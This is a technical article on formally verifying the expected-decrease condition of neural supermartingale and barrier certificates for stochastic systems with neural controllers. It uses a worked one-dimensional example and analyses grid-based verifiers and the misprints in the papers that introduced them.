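# Verifying the expected-decrease condition of neural certificates for stochastic systems with neural controllers

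## What has to be checked, and why noise makes it hard

A neural certificate is a neural network whose output proves a property of a controlled system, such as a pendulum that a motor has to hold upright or a robot that has to reach a charging station without driving off a ledge. The controller is often a neural network too, usually trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and error to collect more reward. This training improves average performance but does not establish how often the controller fails, which a certificate can do. The certificate assigns a number to each state of the system. If that number drops by a fixed amount at every step and can never go below zero, the system must eventually reach its goal.

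This simple argument fails under random disturbances, because a gust of wind, for example, can push the number up. We therefore require only that the number fall on average. A random process whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value is called a supermartingale. Theorems about supermartingales turn an average fall into a guarantee, for instance that the system reaches its goal with probability one, or that it avoids danger with probability at least 0.99. We must still prove that the number falls on average at every one of the infinitely many states in a continuous region, which is hard because the function that computes it is a trained network and therefore irregular.

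Harold Kushner's *On the stability of stochastic dynamical systems* (1965) was an early use of Lyapunov functions, the classical energy-like certificates for systems without noise, to study stability under noise. In the 2000s Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas developed barrier certificates for stochastic safety, which are functions that are low where the system starts and high where it must not go. The version with a fixed expected decrease comes from programming-language research. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced it in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (2013) to prove that programs that make random choices eventually halt. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues applied the idea to control in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), using a neural network as the certificate. Earlier automated searches had mostly used convex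 optimisation to find polynomial certificates, a method that requires polynomial dynamics and copes badly with many state variables. Neural networks remove the restriction to polynomials but make the certificate considerably harder to check.

### The system and a running example

Time runs in discrete steps. If x is the current state, the next state is

x' = f(x, π(x), ω).

Here π is the policy, which maps a state to an action, and f is the dynamics. The noise ω is a random vector drawn independently at each step from the same known distribution. In the resulting closed loop, the next state x' depends only on the current state x and the noise. The methods generally assume that the state space is closed and bounded and that f and π are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in input causes at most a proportional change in output. The certificate V assigns a real number to each state.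 Even with x fixed, V(x') is random, and its expected value, E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))], is an average over ω alone.

A one-dimensional system shows all of this on a scale that fits on paper. Let

x' = x + u + w, with u = −0.5x and w uniform on [−0.1, 0.1].

The states are the numbers in [−1, 1], and the target is the states with |x| at most 0.2. Substituting the policy gives x' = 0.5x + w, so each step halves the state and then shifts it by up to 0.1. Once in the target, the state stays there, because |x'| is at most 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. We use V(x) = |x| as the certificate. It is a small neural network, because |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), where relu(z) = max(z, 0).

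Outside the target, 0.5|x| is larger than 0.1, so the noise is too small to change the sign of the state. Positive and negative disturbances then cancel on average, and the expected value of V(x') is exactly 0.5|x|. So V decreases in expectation by 0.5|x|, which is at least 0.1 outside the target.

The expectation matters even in this example. If the noise took its worst value, +0.1, at every step, a state starting from 1 would run through 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.225 and so on, approaching 0.2 but never reaching it. An argument that has to hold for every possible noise sequence therefore cannot prove arrival, but an argument about averages can, because such a run of noise has probability zero.

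### Three certificates and why they work

**Ranking supermartingales.** A ranking supermartingale (RSM) is a continuous function V that is nonnegative everywhere and satisfies, for some fixed ε > 0,

E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target.

This inequality is the expected-decrease condition. To see what it buys, let T be the number of steps until the system first enters the target, and freeze V from that moment on. At step i the expected value drops by at least ε times the probability that the system is still travelling, P(T > i). Adding up the drops gives

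0 ≤ V(x0) − ε · [P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …].

The sum in brackets equals the expected value of T, so E[T] ≤ V(x0)/ε. Because this expectation is finite, T is finite with probability one, which means the system arrives with probability one. By Markov's inequality, the chance of needing t steps or more is at most V(x0)/(εt). Lechner and colleagues sharpen this to a bound that shrinks exponentially in t for systems whose steps have bounded length. In the running example, the expected arrival time from x0 = 1 is at most 1/0.1 = 10 steps. Without noise the state arrives in three steps, so the bound is valid but loose.

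RSMs differ from the older stochastic Lyapunov functions mainly in the fixed margin ε. For the older functions, any strict decrease is enough, but V must be exactly zero on the target and positive elsewhere. Training a network to be exactly zero on a whole region is awkward, and Lechner and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer RSMs.

**Reach-avoid supermartingales.** An RSM has nothing to say about what happens on the way. If there is also an unsafe set, the natural requirement is that the system reach the target without first entering the unsafe set, with probability at least p. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, defined the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) for this purpose. It is a continuous function V with four properties:

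- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- For some ε > 0, the expected value falls by at least ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

To reach danger, V must climb from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p) although it tends downwards. The maximal inequality for nonnegative supermartingales limits how often that can happen: if Y is such a process, then for any level λ > 0

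P(Y ever reaches λ) ≤ E[Y0]/λ.

To prove this, we stop the process the first time it is at or above λ. Stopping a supermartingale cannot raise its expectation, so the expected stopped value at any time n is at most E[Y0]. It is also at least λ times the probability of having stopped by time n, because the stopped value is at least λ if the process has stopped and nonnegative otherwise. Dividing by λ and letting n grow shows that the probability of ever reaching λ is at most E[Y0]/λ.

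For a RASM, let Y equal V along the trajectory, but set it to 0 permanently once the system enters the target, and hold it at 1/(1 − p) once V reaches that level. Both changes can only lower the value, so Y is still a nonnegative supermartingale. It starts at 1 or less, so by the maximal inequality with λ = 1/(1 − p), it reaches the upper level with probability at most 1 − p. By the same summation as for the RSM, the margin ε prevents Y from staying strictly between 0 and 1/(1 − p) forever. With probability at least p, Y therefore ends at 0, and the system reaches the target without V ever reaching the level required for a state to be unsafe.

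The argument requires p < 1 when the unsafe set is nonempty, because 1/(1 − p) is infinite at p = 1. If there is no unsafe set and p = 1, the definition reduces to that of an RSM.

Suppose the running example starts with |x| at most 0.3 and must avoid |x| ≥ 0.9. The rescaled certificate |x|/0.3 is at most 1 at the start and at least 3 in the unsafe set. Solving 1/(1 − p) = 3 gives a proven safety probability of p = 2/3. The true probability is 1, because |x| is at most 0.25 after one step and only shrinks from there. The square (x/0.3)² also satisfies the expected-decrease condition and is at least 9 in the unsafe set, which raises the proven probability to 8/9. Steeper certificates like this one prove higher probabilities but are harder to check.

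**Stochastic barrier functions.** The third certificate drops the target and asks only for safety over a finite number of steps H. In the form that Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, use, it is a nonnegative function B with B(x) ≥ 1 on the unsafe set, B(x) ≤ γ on the initial set, and

E[B(x')] ≤ B(x) + β at every safe state,

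for some γ, β ≥ 0. The expected value may grow, by at most β per step. The probability of entering the unsafe set within H steps is then at most γ + βH. This too follows from the maximal inequality. Consider B(x_k) + β(H − k), stopped at the first unsafe state. The second term loses β at each step, which pays for the permitted growth of the first, so the sum is a nonnegative supermartingale up to time H. It starts at γ + βH or less, and it is at least 1 if the system becomes unsafe.

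The finite horizon is often unavoidable because Gaussian noise is unbounded and, over unlimited time, will push the state out of any bounded safe set. If β is zero, the bound no longer depends on H, and dividing B by γ (when γ is positive) gives the RASM conditions with an empty target and no margin.

For the running example with the same initial and unsafe sets, B(x) = |x|/0.9 has γ = 1/3. Its expected growth is largest at x = 0, where the noise alone moves the state by 0.05 on average, so β is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. The failure bound reaches 1 at twelve steps and is uninformative from then on. Squaring B lowers γ to 1/9 and β to about 0.004, which reduces the twelve-step bound to about 0.16. The system and the theorem are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from the choice of B, which is what training a certificate is meant to improve.

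### An integral at every state

All three definitions contain simple conditions on the certificate's values and one condition on its expected next value. The simple conditions concern the output of a known network over a known region, so checking them is a standard problem in neural network verification. Noise changes the task for the expected-decrease condition, or for the growth condition if the certificate is a barrier.

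Without noise, a verifier at a given state computes the next state, evaluates V there and compares two numbers. It can also write V(f(x, π(x))) as one explicit formula and hand the formula to a solver that searches a whole region for violations. With noise the left-hand side becomes

E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] = ∫ V(f(x, π(x), ω)) dP(ω),

an integral of the certificate composed with the dynamics and the policy. For most networks nobody has a usable closed form for it.

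In the running example, the single kink in V, at zero, gives the expectation two formulas. Outside the target, the expectation is 0.5|x|. Inside, the noise can carry the state across zero, and the expectation becomes 1.25x² + 0.05. The certificates that Lechner and colleagues verified have a hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, each with its own kink, and every kink can split the noise distribution into pieces that must be integrated separately. The split points also move with x, because the policy and the dynamics shift the point around which the noise spreads the next state.

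The expectation can be estimated without computing the integral by drawing a few thousand noise values and averaging V over the resulting next states. This mean approaches the true expectation as the sample grows, but for any finite sample it can be too low by chance. Suppose a certificate has a narrow spike of height 10,000 that the next state hits with probability one in 10,000. The spike adds 1 to the expectation, but a sample of 1,000 next states misses it about 90 percent of the time, and nothing in the sample then reveals the error. Lechner and colleagues rule sampling out of their verifier because it yields only statistical bounds. A statistical test can attach a confidence level to a sample mean, which is useful but weaker than a proof. Sample means still work well for training, where an error can slow progress but can't make the verification unsound.

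### Two gaps

A computer can evaluate networks at only finitely many points, but a proof of the expected-decrease condition must use those evaluations to cover every noise value and every state. Covering the noise values and covering the states are separate problems with separate errors.

The noise gap is the gap, at a single state, between finitely many noise values and the whole distribution. A common way to close it is to divide the noise space into cells, find an upper bound on V(x') over each cell, and average those bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. The result is never below the true expectation, so any state that passes the check with this bound satisfies the expected-decrease condition. At x = 0.6 in the running example, the next state is 0.3 + w and the exact expectation is 0.3. With a single cell, the bound is the worst case, 0.4. With four equal cells, the worst cases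 are 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, and the bound is their mean, 0.325. More cells bring the bound closer to 0.3, but each requires another evaluation.

The state gap separates the states the verifier has checked from the rest. However many points it tests, uncountably many remain untested between them. The verifier must either show that the condition cannot fail between the points, for instance by checking for a larger decrease at each grid point than the definition requires, or reason about whole regions of states from the start.

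Both errors reduce the same margin. At x = 0.6 the true fall in the certificate is 0.3, and a bound computed with four noise cells guarantees at least 0.275, which leaves plenty to cover neighbouring states. At the edge of the target the true fall is 0.1, and the same four cells guarantee only 0.075. If the method needs more than 0.075 to cover the neighbouring states, the check fails even though V is a valid certificate. This gap between what is true and what a sound check can prove is called conservatism.

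A verifier can reduce conservatism by partitioning the state and noise spaces more finely, but it must evaluate every pair of state and noise cells. With 100 cells per state variable and 10 per noise variable, a system with two of each variable needs a million evaluations, and a system with four of each needs a trillion. Existing discrete-time methods mostly handle low-dimensional systems, which *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) attributes to their partitioning of the state space and sometimes the noise space.

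### Lipschitz constants and interval bounds

Two tools do much of the work of carrying a fact from a point to a region. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function g if

‖g(x) − g(y)‖₁ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖₁ for all x and y,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Knowing g at one point then limits it at every point nearby. The property also passes through expectations: if, for every fixed noise value, V(x') changes by at most L times the change in x, then so does its average over the noise. That makes Lipschitz constants well suited to the state gap.

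The weakness lies in finding L, because computing the smallest valid constant of a neural network is intractable (Badings, Koops and colleagues, *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, 2024). Verifiers therefore use upper bounds, the simplest of which is the product of the layers' constants. Consider V(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals |x|. The first layer sends x to the pair (x, −x), and moving x by 0.1 moves the pair by 0.2 in total, so its constant is 2. The relu step and the final sum each have constant 1. The product is therefore 2, while the true constant of |x| is 1. Since V(0.6) = 0.6, the product bound gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for V at states within 0.1 of 0.6, while the true range is 0.5 to 0.7. The bound is twice as large as necessary because it allows both relu units to respond at once, which never happens. In deep networks,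 such factors can accumulate across layers.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from a box of inputs and pushes its lower and upper ends through the network one layer at a time. Take a network that computes |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x). For x in [0.5, 0.7], relu(x) lies in [0.5, 0.7] and relu(−x) is 0, so IBP returns the exact range, [0.5, 0.7]. For x in [−0.1, 0.3], relu(x) lies in [0, 0.3] and relu(−x) in [0, 0.1], so IBP returns [0, 0.4], although |x| never exceeds 0.3. The bound is loose because IBP does not account for the two units depending on the same x, which prevents them from both being at their maximum. Linear relaxations, which enclose the output between two linear functions of the input, retain some of that dependence. IBP is still tighter here than the Lipschitz bound of 2, which gives [−0.3, 0.5] when applied from the midpoint 0.1. Badings and colleagues also find that IBP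 is generally tighter than a Lipschitz bound when bounding a certificate over a cell. However, a verifier has to run IBP again for every box, while it computes a global Lipschitz constant only once per network. Grid-based verifiers tend to use IBP for the noise cells and a Lipschitz constant for the steps between grid states.

### The learner-verifier loop

A single round of training rarely produces a certificate that passes this check, so the usual procedure alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a candidate V, and sometimes the policy too, by gradient descent on a loss that penalises violations of the conditions at a finite set of states, using sample means in place of the expectations. The verifier then checks the conditions over the whole region with sound bounds. States where it cannot confirm a condition are called counterexamples and are added to the learner's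 training data. Some are hard violations, where the true condition fails and V or the policy has to change. Others result from loose bounds, and a finer partition may be enough to remove them. Badings and colleagues report that a typical benchmark takes 3 to 10 verifier runs of around 20 seconds each. The guarantee depends only on the last run, so the learner can use any heuristic. If time runs out before the verifier confirms all the conditions, the result is "unknown", and the policy may still be safe.

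## Checking a grid of states: the first neural supermartingale verifier

Lechner and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to close the state gap and IBP to close the noise gap. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy had trained neural RSMs in 2021, but only with a single hidden layer and for a restricted class of probabilistic programs. Lechner and colleagues wanted certificates with several layers for systems with general nonlinear dynamics, and they knew of no method for bounding the expected value of a neural network over a probability distribution.

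### The algorithm

The user supplies the dynamics f, the policy π, their Lipschitz constants L_f and L_π, the noise distribution and the target. The algorithm lays a finite grid over the region outside the target, with a mesh size τ such that every state there is within 1-norm distance τ of some grid state. From each grid state it draws N random next states, which the learner uses to compute sample means. It then trains a candidate V, computes a Lipschitz constant L_V of the trained network, and tests one inequality at every grid state. If the inequality holds at all of them, the proof is complete. If it fails at some grid state, the algorithm draws N more next states from that state and trains again, repeating until the proof succeeds or time runs out. The new samples only improve the estimate of the expectation at the failing state, because that state was already in the training data.

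The inequality covers only the expected decrease, but a certificate must also be continuous and nonnegative. Networks of this kind are continuous by construction. On a closed and bounded state space, a continuous V has a finite lower bound −m, so V + m is nonnegative. Adding m raises the current value and the expected next value equally, so V + m satisfies the expected-decrease condition exactly when V does. The verifier can therefore work with a V that takes negative values, which matters for the noise bound.

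Lechner and colleagues want to prove stability, meaning that the system reaches the target with probability one and then stays there. The certificate proves only that the system reaches the target. They assume, without checking, that no noise value can carry the state out of the target once it is inside. The running example satisfies this assumption. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for it with a modified certificate, the stabilizing ranking supermartingale.

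### From grid states to all states

At each grid state y the verifier tests

E[V(f(y, π(y), ω))] < V(y) − τK, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

This condition requires an expected decrease of more than τK, while the definition of an RSM requires only some fixed positive decrease. The extra margin ensures that the expected value also decreases at states near y.

To show that it is enough, we take any state x outside the target and a grid state y within distance τ of x, and apply the same noise value ω to both.

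- The actions π(x) and π(y) differ by at most L_π · τ.
- The state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1) · τ, because the 1-norm adds the two differences.
- The next states differ by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ. The noise contributes nothing, since it is the same in both cases.
- The values of V at the two next states differ by at most L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ.

The last bound holds for every ω, so it also holds for the averages:

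E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ E[V(f(y, π(y), ω))] + τ · L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

The current value can also be lower at x than at y, but only by so much: V(x) ≥ V(y) − τ · L_V. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives

V(x) − E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≥ V(y) − E[V(f(y, π(y), ω))] − τK.

If y passed the test, the right-hand side is positive. Let ε be the smallest value of the right-hand side over all grid states. Because the grid is finite, ε is itself positive, and V falls in expectation by at least ε at every state outside the target. This is the whole correctness theorem. (The printed proof has a plus sign in the middle of the step for V(x) where a minus belongs. Žikelić and colleagues print the same argument correctly, and the result does not change.)

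Because K is proportional to L_V, doubling V doubles both its expected decrease and the decrease that the test requires, so rescaling the certificate does not help. The test is easier to pass when V decreases quickly along the system's path relative to L_V, which bounds how steep V can be anywhere in any direction. If training halves L_V without reducing the expected decrease, the mesh size can double, which with two state variables cuts the number of grid states to a quarter.

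Lechner and colleagues compute L_V by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. In the 1-norm, the constant of a layer with weight matrix W is the largest column sum of absolute weights, max_j Σ_i |W_ij|, because a change in input j affects each output i in proportion to |W_ij|. For a first layer with 128 units, each column sum has 128 terms, so the bound can be large even when each weight is small.

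### Bounding the expectation at one grid state

For the left-hand side of the test, the verifier needs the probability-weighted average of cell bounds from the discussion of the noise gap. With F(ω) = V(f(y, π(y), ω)) at a fixed grid state y, and noise cells C_1, …, C_k, it rests on the inequality

E[F(ω)] ≤ P(C_1) · sup F over C_1 + … + P(C_k) · sup F over C_k.

IBP gives an upper bound on each supremum. The state y and the action π(y) are fixed, so only the noise is an interval. The verifier evaluates the policy network normally and propagates intervals only through the dynamics and the certificate.

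Lechner and colleagues measured the error of this bound on a certificate they had verified for a pendulum. At 100 random states, they computed the bound with partitions of up to about 2,500 cells and compared it with the mean of V over 1,000 sampled next states. They used the sampled mean only for this comparison, not in the proof. The bound was tight with a modest number of cells and converged towards the sampled mean as the partition became finer.

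### When a single weight is enough

The formula in the paper differs from the one above. In place of each cell's own probability, it uses one weight for all cells, "maxvol", the largest volume of any cell. Its sum exceeds the probability-weighted sum by

Σ_i (maxvol − P(C_i)) · sup F over C_i.

The formula gives a valid upper bound if none of these terms is negative. This holds whenever every cell has probability exactly maxvol, or no cell's probability exceeds maxvol and F has a nonnegative supremum on every cell. Otherwise, the formula can give a value that is not an upper bound.

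Volume and probability differ unless the noise is uniform on a region of volume one. In the running example, four equal noise cells have length 0.05 each, and at x = 0.6 their worst cases add up to 1.3. Taken literally, the formula gives 0.05 · 1.3 = 0.065, far below the true expectation of 0.3. A verifier that used this number could accept a false certificate.

In the paper's benchmarks, the literal formula errs in the other direction, by overestimating the expectation. The noise has two independent coordinates, each with a triangular density on [−1, 1] that reaches its maximum value of 1 at 0. The joint density therefore never exceeds 1, so a cell's probability is at most its volume, and the formula gives a valid upper bound for nonnegative V. But the square has area 4, so the weights of equal cells add up to 4 instead of 1. For a certificate that varies little over the noise, the bound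 is then about four times the true expectation, and the test could pass only where V fell by about three quarters in one step. The measured bounds converged to the sampled means, which could not happen with weights that add up to 4, so the implementation must have used probabilities in some form.

When F is negative, the formula can underestimate the true value even if each cell's volume equals its probability. Suppose the noise is uniform on [0, 1], the two cells have lengths 1/4 and 3/4, and F is −1 everywhere. The formula gives 2 · 0.75 · (−1) = −1.5, below the true value of −1. Lechner and colleagues' definition does not exclude this case, because they shift V only after the check. Using equal cells or weighting each cell by its own probability avoids the problem.

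In their main text, Žikelić and colleagues multiply each interval bound by its probability weight, although their appendix still prints the formula with maxvol. They also end the certificate network with a softplus, log(1 + e^z), which is always positive. With both changes, the signs and sizes of the cells no longer matter.

### Unbounded noise

If the noise is Gaussian, any finite partition of its range contains a cell of infinite volume. Lechner and colleagues handle this with the probability integral transform. Let Φ be the distribution function of a noise coordinate, so that Φ(w) is the probability of a value of at most w. If u is uniform on [0, 1], then Φ⁻¹(u) has the same distribution as the original noise. The verifier can therefore treat u as the noise, put Φ⁻¹(u) into the dynamics, and partition [0, 1] instead of the real line. It transforms each noise coordinate separately, so the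 method requires the coordinates to be independent. The new noise is uniform on a cube of volume one, so the probability of a cell equals its volume, and the formula with maxvol is correct if the cells have equal volume.

The transform makes the weights finite, but bounding the suprema takes a separate argument. For a standard Gaussian, four equal cells of [0, 1] correspond to noise values below −0.67, between −0.67 and 0, between 0 and 0.67, and above 0.67. The two outer intervals are still infinitely long. If the verifier propagated them through x + u + w and then through |x|, it would get an infinite bound and could prove nothing. The method avoids this by assuming that the dynamics always lead back into a bounded state space, for instance because the system clips its state at the boundary. If the interval calculation uses this assumption, an outer cell contributes at most its probability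 times the largest value of V on the state space.

### The running example

In the running example the dynamics add their inputs, so L_f = 1. The policy u = −0.5x has L_π = 0.5, and the layer product for |x| is L_V = 2. Therefore

K = 2 · (1 · (0.5 + 1) + 1) = 5.

The true expected decrease outside the target is 0.5|x|, which changes by only 0.5 per unit of x, so K is ten times as large as it needs to be. Part of the excess comes from the layer product. The true Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1, which would reduce K to 2.5. The bound also treats the policy as adding movement, although it actually counteracts the state. As a result, the bound allows differences between states to grow by a factor of 1.5, while the closed loop halves them. Correcting this as well would bring K to 1.5. The remaining factor of three arises because the proof bounds V(x) and its expected next value separately, as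 if one could fall while the other rose, although in this system they always rise and fall together.

Now split the noise into k equal cells, each of width 0.2/k. For x of at least 0.2 the next state is never negative, so V is largest at the right end of each cell. On average the right ends lie half a cell width above the noise, which adds 0.1/k to the expectation. The bound on the expected next value is then 0.5x + 0.1/k, and the test becomes

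0.1/k + 5τ < 0.5x.

It is hardest to pass at the edge of the target, where the right-hand side is 0.1.

| Noise cells k | Added by the noise bound at x = 0.2 | Mesh size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | none is small enough |
| 2 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | below 0.018 |
| no limit | 0 | below 0.02 |

With a single noise cell, the verifier assumes the worst noise value at every step, and under that assumption the state never reaches the target. The test fails at every grid state with |x| up to 0.2 + 10τ. A finer grid narrows this band but can't remove it. V is already a valid certificate, so more training would not help.

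More noise cells allow a coarser grid, but only up to a point. The region outside the target has a total length of 1.6, and each grid state covers a length of 2τ. The verifier needs about 80 grid states and 160 interval evaluations with two noise cells, compared with about 45 grid states and 450 evaluations with ten. In this example, using more than two cells adds more evaluations than the coarser grid saves.

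With a uniform grid, most of the computation also goes to states that need little of it. At x = 1 the right-hand side of the test is 0.5, so one noise cell and any mesh size below 0.08 would be enough. Lechner and colleagues suggest varying the grid's resolution across the state space to reduce the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Passing the test also gives a value for ε, which is conservative too. With ten noise cells and a mesh size of 0.01, the guaranteed fall at the edge of the target is 0.1 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.04, while the true fall is 0.1. The bound on the expected arrival time from x = 1 therefore rises from 10 steps to 25.

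### The training loss and a reversed sign

The learner minimises a sum of two terms. One of them mirrors the test. At each grid state x it computes

max(sample mean of V over next states − V(x) + τK, 0)

and averages the result over the grid. A state adds to the loss only if the estimated fall is smaller than τK. In the experiments the learner started with N = 20 next states per grid state and used τ = 0.1 in the loss, while the verifier's mesh size was 0.01 or 0.002. It therefore aimed for a margin 10 or 50 times as large as the verifier's. Lechner and colleagues give numerical stability and the looseness of the expectation bound as reasons.

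They also prove, using the law of large numbers, that if V passes the test and L_V stays below a set threshold, the loss tends to zero with probability one as the number of samples grows. The theorem assumes that the loss and the test use the same τ, but the experiments used different values. The converse is false. If V is constant, L_V and K are zero, so this term of the loss is also zero, but V fails the test's strict inequality because it never decreases.

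The other term is meant to keep L_V small. Its threshold is

ρ = δ / (τ · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)),

where δ is a parameter, set to 4 in the experiments. At L_V = ρ the required fall τK equals δ. The preprint prints the penalty as max(ρ − L_V, 0), which is zero for steep certificates and positive for flat ones. For the running example, with δ = 4 and τ = 0.1, the threshold is 4/(0.1 · 2.5) = 16. The certificate |x|, with L_V = 2, would incur a penalty of 14, and gradient descent would make it steeper. That is the opposite of what the verifier needs.

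The sign is almost certainly a misprint. Lechner and colleagues describe the term as an incentive for L_V not to exceed the threshold, and their convergence proof sets the penalty to zero whenever L_V is at most ρ. Later papers that use the same method have the opposite sign. Both Žikelić and colleagues and *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) penalise max(product of the layer constants − ρ, 0), with ρ as a fixed tolerance. If the code had contained the wrong sign, training would have produced certificates that are harder to verify, but verified certificates would still be valid because verification does not use the loss.

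The same loss can also train the policy, with the policy's weights as additional parameters. Any policy that then passes the check is stable, but the loss does not reward good performance.

### The experiments

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on two two-dimensional systems. The first is linear except that it clips the action to [−1, 1]. The second is an inverted pendulum, a common test problem in reinforcement learning. Its state variables are the angle and the angular velocity, and its action is a torque. Both systems have triangular noise. The state space is the set of states with 1-norm at most 0.5, and the target is the set with 1-norm at most 0.2.

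The policies had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units each, and the certificates had one such layer. Lechner and colleagues trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and added a penalty on the policy's Lipschitz constant L_π, because K depends on it. A plot of the first system shows why the target has to be a region rather than a point. Without noise the policy brings the state to rest at a single point, but with noise the states are still scattered after 200 steps.

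The method verified both systems. The linear system took 4 rounds of the learner-verifier loop and 559 seconds, with a mesh size of 0.002. The pendulum took 2 rounds and 176 seconds, with a mesh size of 0.01. These times cover the whole algorithm, including training, on a machine with four processor cores and one consumer graphics card. Lechner and colleagues also used the pendulum's certificate and its ε to compute bounds on the expected arrival time, whose contour lines run from 2 to 18 steps.

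The two headline times come from different settings. For the pendulum, the verifier subdivided grid cells that failed the test instead of sending them straight back to the learner, and for the linear system it did not. The supplement reports both settings for both systems:

| System | Subdivides failing cells | Rounds | Mesh size | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | 4 | 0.002 | 559 |
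| Linear | yes | 4 | 0.01 | 3,007 |
| Pendulum | no | 5 | 0.002 | 2,020 |
| Pendulum | yes | 2 | 0.01 | 176 |

Subdivision made the runtime more than ten times shorter for the pendulum but more than five times longer for the linear system, and Lechner and colleagues conclude that whether it helps depends on the system. The headline figures are therefore from the faster setting for each system, and a user would not know in advance which setting that is. The table gives only one time per setting, so it does not show how much the runtime varies between training runs.

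Covering the region outside the target with a square grid takes about 4,200 states at mesh size 0.01 and about 105,000 at mesh size 0.002. With 100 noise cells per state, one pass over the finer grid would take more than ten million interval evaluations. For the linear system, the printed matrices give L_f = 1, so K = L_V · (L_π + 2). If L_V were 10 and L_π were 3, the certificate would have to fall by 0.5 per step at every state of the coarser grid, but by only 0.1 on the finer one.

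## Retraining on counterexamples: reaching a goal while avoiding danger

Lechner and colleagues' verifier can confirm that a system reaches its target, but their certificate does not restrict where the system goes on the way. Žikelić and colleagues kept the grid test but extended the learner-verifier loop to train a policy together with a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) restated the loop in a general form that also covers RSMs and stochastic barrier functions. A user can run the loop to learn a new policy, verify a fixed one by training only the certificate, or repair one that another method produced.

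### One pass through the loop

Training the policy and certificate networks at once tends to be unstable, because each depends on the other and the terms of the loss differ in scale. Žikelić and colleagues therefore pretrain the policy with proximal policy optimisation, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. The resulting policy usually heads for the target, but it comes with no guarantee.

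The learner then trains the certificate V on three finite sets of states: C_init from the initial set, C_unsafe from the unsafe set, and C_decrease from the region outside the target. Each set has its own loss term, which corresponds to one of the RASM conditions.

| Condition | What the verifier checks | Loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: V ≤ 1 | IBP upper bound is at most 1 on every cell that overlaps the initial set | largest value of max(V(x) − 1, 0) over C_init |
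| Safety: V ≥ 1/(1 − p) | IBP lower bound is at least 1/(1 − p) on every cell that overlaps the unsafe set | largest value of max(1/(1 − p) − V(x), 0) over C_unsafe |
| Expected decrease | grid test with margin τK | average of max(sample mean of V over next states − V(x) + τK, 0) over C_decrease |

The remaining condition, V ≥ 0, needs neither a loss nor a check, because the network ends in a softplus.

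The initial and safety terms each depend only on the worst state in their set. The decrease term is an average, so a few states where V rises can add very little to it, and training can end with a low loss but a certificate that fails. A constant V is no longer a solution, as it was with the RSM loss, because its initial and safety terms add up to at least p/(1 − p), which is 9 for p = 0.9.

Two further terms penalise large Lipschitz constants in the policy and the certificate, which conflicts with the safety term. V must rise from at most 1 on the initial set to at least 10 on the unsafe set for p = 0.9, and to at least 100 for p = 0.99. L_V must therefore be at least this increase divided by the distance between the two sets. Logarithmic certificates later eased this conflict. The implementation also includes a term that encourages V to reach its minimum in the target. Žikelić and colleagues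 found that this term sometimes kept the policy from drifting away from its goal.

The two networks meet in the decrease term, which can shrink because V changes shape or because the policy sends the system somewhere else.

When training stops, the verifier runs the checks in the table. It applies the grid test only where the definition requires a decrease. To find these places, it collects every cell that contains a non-target state and has an IBP lower bound on V below 1/(1 − p), then tests their corners. If the lower bound is loose, the verifier tests more cells than necessary, but it never misses a cell that needs testing.

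Cells that straddle a boundary make the checks slightly stricter than the conditions. In the running example, V(x) = |x|/0.3, the initial states are |x| ≤ 0.3, the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 0.9, and the cells have width 0.04 and line up with the edge of the target. The cell [0.28, 0.32] overlaps the initial set, and V reaches 1.07 there, so the check fails even though V is at most 1 at every initial state. Rescaling V to |x|/0.32 makes this check pass. But the cell [0.88, 0.92] overlaps the unsafe set, and the rescaled V is only 2.75 at its lower end, so the proven probability drops from 2/3 to about 0.64. A finer grid, or one that lines up with all the boundaries, recovers the lost probability.

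The algorithm adds each grid state that fails the decrease test to C_decrease, and it adds corners of failing cells to C_init or C_unsafe if they lie in the corresponding region. The learner retrains both networks on the enlarged sets, the verifier moves to a finer grid, and the cycle repeats until every check passes or time runs out. In the printed algorithm, the three sets start with the verifier's whole first grid, so the first round of failures adds no new states. Ansaripour and colleagues start training on a coarser grid than the verifier's, so even the first counterexamples are informative.

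The pseudocode also checks fewer corners than the correctness theorem requires. The theorem requires the test to pass at every collected corner, but the pseudocode considers only corners that lie outside the target and have V below 1/(1 − p). A corner inside the target can be the nearest grid state to some states outside it, and the proof for those states depends on the test at that corner. Taken literally, the pseudocode could therefore accept a certificate that rises just outside the target. The description in the main text matches the theorem, since a failure at a corner inside the target blocks the proof, although that corner is not added to the training data.

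### When to retrain and when to refine

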